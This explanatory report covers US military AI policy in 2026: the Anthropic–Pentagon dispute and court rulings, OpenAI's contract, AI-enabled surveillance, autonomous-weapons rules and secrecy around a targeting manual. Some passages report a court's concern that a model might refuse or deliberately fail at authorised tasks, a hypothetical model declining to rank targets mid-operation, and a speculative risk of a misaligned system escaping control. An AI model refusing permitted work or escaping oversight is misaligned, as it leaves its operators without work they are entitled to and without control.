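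These effects would multiply one another. If a war made each of three events 50% more likely (deploying a badly aligned system, giving it dangerous powers and failing to stop it), the overall risk would be about 3.4 times as high. If war made people more cautious and each chance fell by a third, the risk would drop to about 30% of its former level. Kempkey and colleagues give no such numbers because they think the evidence is too thin. They call the hypothesis "the most speculative of the three" in their paper and treat it as a priority for research, not a settled finding. The other two are that smaller wars make great-power war more likely and that they make terrorism more harmful. The most speculative hypothesis also depends on smaller states or armed groups obtaining highly capable AI.

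The war in Ukraine supports part of the argument, since jamming and a shortage of time have pushed both armies towards greater autonomy. But their drones mostly use narrow software, which can kill the wrong people without escaping anyone's control in the sense the researchers mean. The Pentagon's January strategy is evidence that governments can rush even without a smaller war. Hegseth accepted the risks of imperfect alignment seven weeks before the attack on Iran, citing a race with rivals. The researchers are unsure whether smaller wars would add much to the pressure that this competition already creates.

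## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. That could include uses Anthropic had refused, because American law permits autonomous weapons and lets the government buy a great deal of data about its citizens.

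### Two conditions

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Claude also ran on classified networks, and the military reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera). In his AI strategy that same month, Hegseth directed officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, which ruled out Anthropic's two conditions.

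Talks collapsed in February. Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, the Associated Press reports, and President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that today's best models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law hadn't caught up with what AI can do. He had no objection to foreign intelligence work or to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He called such surveillance illegal. If that was true of the department's intentions, the conditions would have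 barely restricted what it did, and the real disagreement was over who sets them.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described much wider restrictions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in the Iran war. Perhaps he was describing Anthropic's ordinary customer terms, while the company was describing the contract it had offered the Pentagon.

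### Two designations and two courts

In March the Pentagon twice declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, each time under a different statute. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that each statute has its own route to judicial review, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

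| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the DC Circuit) |
| First ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | In April, three judges refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | Three judges upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |
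| Appeals | The government appealed against the March order on 2 April | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

One provision bars federal courts from reviewing what the government did under its authority to exclude a supplier if the government limits disclosure of that decision. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a legal site, Anthropic had several ways around this bar. Both courts later heard the company's arguments. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it did not receive one Pentagon determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

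In March, Lin wrote that the department was using the designation to punish Anthropic for criticising the department's position in the press, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. She also found that the government had not shown that a company that insists on usage restrictions might later sabotage its product. Her August decision made the ruling against the designation final in her court. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that one of her reasons was that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it. The government would be unlikely to do that with a company it seriously suspected of sabotage.

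The Washington judges deferred more to the government from the start. In April they sided with the government after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reports. In early June the Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed its designation, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

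### Why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon

The September ruling depended on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to fail at work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

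The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after the Pentagon had installed it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A model on an isolated network stays the same until somebody installs a new version. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

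A model's refusal can do real damage in a military system. Suppose a contractor builds planning software on Claude, and the model declines to rank targets in the middle of an operation. The commander loses time and may not know whether the software has broken down or is following its training. That is a good reason to test for refusals or to buy another model for that job. It is a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk, particularly when the supplier announced its restrictions in advance, which a saboteur would not have done.

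The majority's reasoning could also apply to other companies, because every major laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests. Several of the models that Touchent tested, for example, would not answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling stretches a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. Anthropic also warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The judges might answer that few other companies have fought the Pentagon over their restrictions. But then the law's application would depend on how openly a company disagrees, which was Lin's objection.

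### Where the dispute stands

Under this ruling, the Pentagon can now remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use them. By 11 September, officials were ready to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which leaves open whether it used Claude for anything else.

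The full appeals court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians had urged it to grant a rehearing. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief supporting the Pentagon that uses Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI against the company. The government filed its opposition to rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

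Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are only a rough guide, since appeals courts deny most petitions for rehearing.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, an estimate no court has confirmed. The company still raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. The Pentagon hasn't treated everything from Anthropic as a threat. In May, Michael called the company's Mythos model, which is good at finding and fixing security flaws, "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

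### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made a new deal with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks failed, as JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to models directing autonomous weapons, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. The excerpts it published from the deal bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

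Responding to concerns that the Pentagon would rewrite the policy, OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser version wouldn't apply. It also planned to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved, so they couldn't operate on a drone that had lost its connection.

After criticism, OpenAI announced an addition to its agreement in which the Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data about them. On paper, this comes close to Anthropic's second condition and addresses the gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. How much it protects Americans depends largely on the word "intentionally", because software that searches a huge database for foreign spies will also process data about many Americans whom nobody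 set out to watch.

xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses without a public fight. Outsiders can't compare the companies' terms properly because the full contracts are not public. Judging by what OpenAI released, the Pentagon was willing to accept limits that restated its own rules, and was willing to go somewhat further on surveillance. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the Pentagon's rules said.

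### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's management. If a handful of companies make all the leading models and each bans the same uses, people nobody elected will be setting military policy through their terms of service. Aircraft makers don't choose which missions their planes fly. The military also needs to know before a war which tools will work, and a vague term such as "mass surveillance" could lead to a dispute with the supplier during the fighting.

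Anthropic can reply that declining to sell something is different from governing. The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere and did so within days. Much of this work is also classified, and voters can't judge uses they never hear about. The comparison with aircraft is limited too, because an aircraft maker tells its customer how much weight a wing can carry, and a buyer who ignores the figure takes a risk that the maker understands better.

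Reliability is partly a factual question. Anthropic has seen how its models fail across millions of uses, while the Pentagon knows the weapons and the conditions of battle. Independent tests of a particular weapon would be better evidence than either side's general confidence, but someone would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable. Reliability would also change as models improve, so the first condition makes more sense as a temporary limit than a permanent one.

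The argument against surveillance applies even if the model makes no mistakes, because a model that read everyone's records perfectly would be more useful to a government that wanted to watch its critics. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. Until it does, a company's refusal is a poor substitute because it binds only that company. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon began using rival companies' models on the same networks.

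The designation is harder to defend than the demand for all lawful uses. The government could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought other models without also barring its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The government replies that a contractor's product could contain a restricted model without anyone noticing. Requiring contractors to disclose which models they use, and to show that the product does what the military ordered, would address that problem more directly.

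### What language models add to domestic surveillance

Governments have long held more information about people than anyone could read. A language model changes this in two ways.

AI helps join records that were never meant to be combined. A data broker may sell a list of phone locations with no names on it. If a phone is usually at one address overnight and at a particular school during working hours, a property register and the school's staff page are often enough to identify its owner. Purchases, number-plate records and social media posts can then reveal the person's religion, illnesses and friends. Older software could do some of this, but programmers first had to match the databases' formats. A model can handle misspelled names, scanned forms and records in other languages.

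The second change is that a model can read all of this material. Suppose the file on each American runs to 20,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes for one file. Reading the files on all 340 million people would take about 453 million hours, or a year's work for some 227,000 full-time staff. If a model can read a file for five cents, an invented but plausible price, reading all of them would cost $17 million. Human readers used to be too expensive to assign to people whom no official had any particular reason to investigate, and that protected those people.

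Screening a whole population with software also produces many mistakes. If the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people as a threat, it will flag about 340,000 innocent people in a country of 340 million. Even if the country held 1,000 real plotters and the software caught them all, only about one flag in 340 would be correct. Patriot crews faced the same base-rate problem when identifying aircraft, but here the mistakes threaten people's livelihoods and liberty.

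Investigators could legitimately use a model to find a trafficking network in seized messages or trace a foreign spy's contacts within hours. A model could also reduce intrusion by searching files for one fact and showing an analyst only the matches. The danger comes from using the same ability on everyone, with no prior suspicion.

### What the law allows

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of someone's phone location history from the phone company. The case did not concern data that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data, and that staff had received permission to search Americans' location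 data five times in two and a half years. A model with access to the same data could run thousands of such searches in an afternoon.

Other laws help in particular situations:

- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. It governs how agencies collect communications more than how they analyse data they already hold.
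- The Posse Comitatus Act keeps the armed forces out of most civilian law enforcement, but another statute lets them pass on information that they come across in normal operations.
- The Pentagon's own intelligence rules limit what its agencies may collect about Americans. They treat information that the public can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

Parnell was therefore right that much mass surveillance, such as tapping everyone's phone, would be illegal, but a government could still do a great deal of it with records it had bought lawfully, as Amodei said. The main legal gap is that these rules mostly apply to one source at a time, while the intrusion comes from combining sources. A promise to follow existing law would leave this gap open. Ayoub (2026) warns in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that without better oversight military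 AI could endanger civil liberties as well as lives.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are looser than Anthropic's first condition. Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons if they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and must stop or get further instructions if it can't. Operators need controls they can understand and training in the system's limits.

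Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. Michael, a leading advocate of faster AI adoption, is one of the three officials at the first stage because he is under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks, roughly as Patriot does in automatic mode. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

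The directive's requirement depends on the word "appropriate", which it does not define. One officer might check each tank on a screen before a drone attacks it, while another might send the drone to search a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attack any tank it finds. Both have used judgement, the second about the area, the timing and the reliability of the software. The Congressional Research Service reads the requirement as flexible in this way, calling for human involvement in decisions about how and where to use a weapon but not for manual control of it.

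There is a good reason for this flexibility. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and a rule suited to a drone hunt would be too slow to protect it. But the flexibility also makes the standard very difficult to break, because it sets no number of seconds, size of search area or density of civilians beyond which human judgement becomes inadequate. A company that agrees to follow the directive has promised careful testing and high-level review, but not that a person will choose each target.

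Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit. He added, according to AP, that people must be confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That standard is more concrete than "appropriate", and a weapon used in a crowded city would have difficulty meeting it.

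### The memorandum of 5 June 2026

On 5 June, while the dispute was still in the courts, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days to reflect advances in AI. In the same memorandum, he told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He called for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and barred agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance of Americans.

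The ban on *unlawful* surveillance adds little, because existing law already forbids it, and it does not address Anthropic's concern about surveillance that is legal. The order on autonomous weapons could matter more, by making the rules either stricter or looser. A revised directive might define human judgement more tightly, set rules for software that changes after approval and cover AI agents that choose targets for other weapons. Or it might shorten the senior review or widen the exemptions. AP's account does not indicate which the White House prefers.

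The 90-day deadline, counted from 5 June, passed on 3 September, and the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. The Pentagon might have missed the deadline, or finished a revision and withheld it from the public, as it has with its new targeting manual. This matters to contractors because a promise to follow "department policy" gives little assurance to a company that can't read the policy.

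Congress included a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons in a recent defence act, according to LawAI, which studies law and AI. Another section of the act created a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI, with a report to Congress due by 31 January 2027. In September 2026 the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put speed and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

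### What the October 2026 audit found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance on "responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, describes the guidance as a way to make systems safe and trustworthy while speeding up their adoption. The guidance has six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding, though the GAO's Alissa Czyz says the department had signalled that staff should carry them out.

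The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. The ten included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses in February, so the sample covered under 3% of them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

| Answer | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
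| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the teams had at least begun to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The six that identified risks may be the more careful ones, since every weapon has risks and a team that finds none may not have looked. The four without matching requirements are more worrying, because contractors build and test what the requirements specify. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states this result more strongly, saying that four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets at all. Neither wording shows that those projects were unsafe, since a team could test thoroughly without a written requirement.

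Ten projects are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, which it didn't, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also describing their own projects, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The survey is good evidence that some serious projects have gaps, but it doesn't reliably show how common those gaps are.

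The findings about the oversight office don't have this weakness, because they concern the whole department. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. By April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in its own plan. A council in which parts of the department discuss these problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four components told the GAO that during this gap they had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

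Three people overseeing 378 projects would have 126 each, which leaves less than two days a year per project, assuming about 220 working days. They don't have to inspect every project themselves, since the teams and the military services have their own testers, but they can't offer much help to the officials who told the GAO they wanted more expertise.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University argues that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. Commanders learn from testing when a system will fail, which is useful even if they care only about winning. Hegseth's strategy treats many such checks as delays. Sometimes they are, and a review that adds six months without finding anything is harmful in a war. But it is hard to know which checks are worth keeping when so few people are available to carry them out.

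The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the staffing shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both. Officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. By 22 October the Pentagon had done neither.

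## The unpublished US targeting manual, and why governments withhold information

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of *Joint Targeting*, the manual that explains how American forces choose what to attack. The new edition isn't classified, but the Pentagon didn't release or announce it. The public found out on 25 June, when Bloomberg News described a copy its reporters had reviewed.

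### What the manual contains

A new chapter on the future of targeting says that in today's systems a person initiates each action, and it predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human would then be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", which matters most when reviewers run out of time. If software proposes 50 targets and an officer can examine only 20 before a deadline, the other 30 are not attacked under today's rule. Under the future arrangement, the software would attack those 30 unless the officer halted the strikes without having examined the targets. The chapter adds that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

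The manual also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It says that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the AI chapter and new material on reducing civilian harm were the key updates, and that the revision had taken several years.

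The Pentagon's public statements are simpler. An official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Around the time of the manual's approval, Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

These statements don't strictly contradict the manual, because they describe the present and the chapter describes the future. The chapter also may not be an instruction, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) bases doctrine on existing capabilities but allows "futures chapters" about possible challenges. Still, someone told that a human is "always" in the loop would be unlikely to guess that the same department was preparing its commanders for systems without one.

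The difference matters more because, as Lyngaas reports, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they can use AI. Any such limit has to come from internal policy and doctrine, and the public can't assess those without reading them.

Some earlier editions are public. The American Civil Liberties Union holds a copy of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) released under a Freedom of Information Act request. One requester waited 154 days for the next edition, from 2013, and received it "without excision", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *JP 3-60 Joint Targeting and U.S. Targeted Killings*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is in the Pentagon's online reading room. Bloomberg found nothing newer available to the public. Neither the Biden administration's September 2024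 edition nor its successor was available.

### Ways of withholding information

Classification is the most formal way to withhold information. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, officials could classify information as confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, secret if the expected damage was serious, and top secret if it was exceptionally grave. The order forbade them to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Classification also leaves gaps in public estimates of military AI funding. The Brennan Center's count of at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016 excludes secret ones.

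The targeting manual shows that a government can withhold a document without classifying it. The Joint Staff sorts its manuals into unclassified, classified and "controlled unclassified information", which agencies must protect although it isn't secret. Each manual's sponsoring office decides who may see it. The manuals that the public can't have are in an online library that requires a military identity card. Bloomberg doesn't report whether the targeting manual has the "controlled" label.

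People can request unclassified documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but they need to know what to ask for. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs once listed the titles of their classified directives on their websites, where requesters could find them. The lists disappeared from both sites in 2017, according to the National Security Archive's *Classified Directives Listings Disappear from DOD and JCS Websites*.

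Governments can also exempt military AI from disclosure rules that apply to other AI. US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but leave out national security systems. Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to make separate lists of high-impact national security AI, but made no provision for publishing them. In the European Union, Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion removes the Act's documentation and registration duties, though member states may still publish what they like. If an army's software is also put to civilian use, the Act applies to that use.

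Contracts with private suppliers can hide the terms on which the military uses AI. In May 2026 one of the companies supplying AI for classified networks said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026), but outsiders could not verify what those situations were. The Intercept (2026) later obtained contract documents, including one contract that reflects OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September it was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents from the other companies.

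Israel still has a military censor, who can stop news organisations from publishing material on security. Until July 2022 the censor barred Israeli media from reporting that the army used armed drones, although foreign media had written about them for years. In 2024 the censor blocked 1,635 articles and cut parts of another 6,265, according to +972 Magazine.

British ministers have no such censor, but they can ask a court to ban reporting. In 2022 a defence official accidentally leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. In September 2023 the Ministry of Defence obtained an order to protect the applicants from the Taliban, which banned reporting of the leak and of the order itself. The government then ran a secret resettlement scheme. A judge lifted the order in July 2025, after an official review had found that being on the list was unlikely by itself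 to make someone a target. He said the order had created a "scrutiny vacuum". The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a government can keep a large leak out of the news for nearly two years, even in a democracy with a free press.

China has restricted information it had already published. In 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies had helped prompt Beijing's wider restrictions on data, because researchers had used open Chinese sources to write about sensitive subjects such as military technology.

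### Reasons that governments state

In the statements that Bloomberg printed, neither the Pentagon nor the Joint Staff explained why the manual is unavailable. We can still check whether the reasons governments usually give for military secrecy apply to it.

The most common reason for withholding information is that rivals would gain an advantage from it. After the Supreme Court narrowed an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act in 2011, the Pentagon repeatedly asked Congress for a new one to cover unclassified tactics and procedures, arguing that adversaries could study them for weaknesses. The same argument could justify withholding parts of the manual. If the manual explains how staff resolve conflicting reports about a target, an enemy could learn which false reports would delay an attack longest.

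This is a poor reason to withhold the whole manual. The Pentagon released the complete 2013 edition, and China learns little from a general sentence about AI initiating actions when the Pentagon already promises agents for "kill chain execution" in its public strategy. A simpler solution is to put controlled or classified material in a separate appendix, as the Joint Staff's own rules tell authors to do when possible. According to those rules, putting classified material in an appendix makes the rest easier to release.

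Governments also keep secrets to protect their sources. If a published report quotes an intercepted phone call, the caller can learn that someone was listening. A manual on procedure contains little material of this kind, and officials could black out what there is.

Diplomats sometimes ask for confidentiality to leave themselves room to bargain. In Geneva, the United States was resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons while its officials stressed human control. A published chapter about completely autonomous systems would have given treaty supporters a useful quotation. It might also have limited what American negotiators could offer. This reason fits the manual better than protecting sources does, but no official has given it. Negotiating positions also change faster than doctrine, so they would justify delaying publication better than withholding the manual indefinitely.

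### Reasons that critics infer

Critics often suspect officials of trying to avoid legal trouble. The manual's warning about over-reliance on AI could hurt the government if a commander later trusted a bad AI recommendation, because it would show that the Pentagon knew the risk. The approval also came soon after the Minab strike, while the Pentagon was investigating it. But the strike can't explain why the 2024 edition, which predates it, is also unavailable.

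Another suspected motive is fear of opposition from the public or employees, such as Google faced over Project Maven in 2018. Maven began as a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video. Google supplied AI for it as a subcontractor of a lesser-known company, which made its role hard to spot. In a 2017 internal email, the chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business advised colleagues planning the publicity to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". After news of the work broke in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

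The email is unusually direct evidence that someone wanted to hide military AI work to avoid a backlash, though it came from the company, not the government. The protest had a limited effect. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir's version is now used in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Google has since returned to military work, and in 2026 it was one of seven companies supplying AI for classified networks, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Analysts at Fudan University cite press reports that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

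The Pentagon has reacted to criticism of its doctrine by hiding more of it. In 2005 critics publicised two draft doctrines, one on nuclear operations and one on detainees. Human Rights Watch warned that the detainee draft would formalise holding "enemy combatants" without the protections of the Geneva Conventions. The Pentagon then took down its entire online doctrine library, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MORONS*, and cancelled the nuclear draft the following year. There is no evidence that it withheld the 2026 manual to avoid criticism. When Bloomberg asked about the new edition, the Joint Staff called the revisions "significant" rather than playing them down.

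Institutional habit explains more than any of these reasons. Reading the current joint manuals online requires a military identity card, whatever their subject (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025). *DoD Doctrine on Nuclear Operations Published, Taken Offline* (Aftergood, 2019) describes how the Joint Chiefs published an unclassified, "mostly familiar" overview of nuclear operations in 2019 and moved it to the restricted library within days. The Federation of American Scientists had already saved a copy and kept it online.

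Releases can be just as haphazard. In 2016 a 230-page rulebook on selecting targets appeared online, and the Pentagon wasn't sure how it had got there, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. This looks more like offices withholding documents by default than officials weighing each one. Habit would also explain why two administrations withheld successive editions of *Joint Targeting*. But this doesn't prove that habit is the reason, and officials can use a routine refusal to conceal a worse motive.

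### The double black box

Publishing a manual would tell outsiders how the military intends to use AI, but they would still struggle to learn what the AI did in a particular attack. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes this problem as one black box inside another. The outer box is government secrecy, and the inner one is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand.

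If an AI agent leaves a clinic out of a target file and a missile hits the clinic, secrecy may prevent the public from learning that an agent prepared the file. An investigator with full clearance could learn this, but may find that nobody can say why the agent left the clinic out. Declassifying the file would reveal the agent's role without explaining the omission, and a more understandable model would help only the people allowed to examine it.

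Deeks, who worked as a lawyer in the State Department and the White House, focuses much of her argument on the insiders who are supposed to check secret programmes on the public's behalf. Patel, who reviewed the book, highlights Deeks's account of how these checks fail. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress won't necessarily know what caused an AI-powered weapon to fail or how much autonomy it had, so they may not know which incidents to investigate further. They also may not want to know, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

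Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports to Congress, as existing laws do for covert action. She would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint congressional committee on AI. Patel thinks reporting would help but doubts that covert action is the right model. A covert operation is a single event that officials can report, whereas battlefield software may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Nobody could read a report on every decision, so Congress would have to choose what triggers one, such as any strike on a site that the software had wrongly labelled as military.

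Deeks also wants "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI. Patel isn't optimistic, because agencies could answer with boilerplate, but she points to an encouraging precedent. Congress required officials to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public learned a good deal about how surveillance programmes worked from the published versions, even though they were partly blacked out. If the government can publish those, it can probably publish more about military AI than it now does. The targeting manual should be one of the easier cases, since it is ordinary prose and only the outer box of secrecy keeps people from reading it.

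### When a democracy can justify a secret

In his essay *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that citizens need information to hold a government to account, but that some policies they support would fail if everyone knew the details. He considers two compromises. A government can keep a secret for a limited time, or it can publish the outline of a policy and hide the specifics. Both help, but someone still has to decide how long the secret lasts and how much it covers. If officials decide this in secret too, citizens can't object when the secrecy goes too far.

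Thompson therefore argues that a secret is justified only if the decision to keep it is open to public debate. He calls this second-order publicity. For example, a city can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars, and approve them without publishing the number plates.

The British court order failed this test because its existence was secret. The American manual passes only in part. The Joint Staff's rules on doctrine are public, so anyone can learn that some manuals are restricted and which kind of office decides. Congress and the press can debate those rules. But the Pentagon gave no public reason for withholding this manual, and citizens had no way to know that a chapter on autonomous targeting existed until Bloomberg reported it.

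Thompson's test is difficult to apply when admitting that a secret exists would give it away. A government that announces it is withholding a report on a flaw in a certain radar tells its enemies that the radar has a flaw. Officials could explain such a decision to a congressional committee instead, though that would be less public than Thompson requires. *Joint Targeting* doesn't raise this problem, since the manual's existence is already public knowledge.

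### What outsiders can add

Secrecy is easiest to defend when an enemy could use the information to develop countermeasures. People in Zaporizhzhia put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse Russian drones, and they could do it better if they knew exactly which shapes the software detects. An army that published its own drones' targeting criteria would help the enemy build decoys, and its soldiers could die as a result. Intelligence agencies likewise limit secrets to people who need them because breaches can endanger lives (Fortune, 2026). Secrecy may also help officers write more candidly, since they might leave their doubts about AI out of a manual if they expected journalists to quote it.

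Supporters of secrecy can also argue that rivals won't reciprocate. China doesn't publish its targeting procedures, so if the US published its own, China would gain information and give none in return. Cleared members of Congress, inspectors and military lawyers can still look for mistakes without revealing the procedures to an enemy.

The best reply is that insiders share files and assumptions, so they can share mistakes. On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The military said it had stopped an imminent attack, and its top general called the strike "righteous". Reporters from The New York Times used security-camera footage and interviews to show that the driver of the targeted car worked for an aid group and had probably been loading water containers, not explosives. The Pentagon, which was also investigating, admitted its mistake on 17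 September. It might have reached the same conclusion without the press, but the reporters made the case much harder to dismiss quietly.

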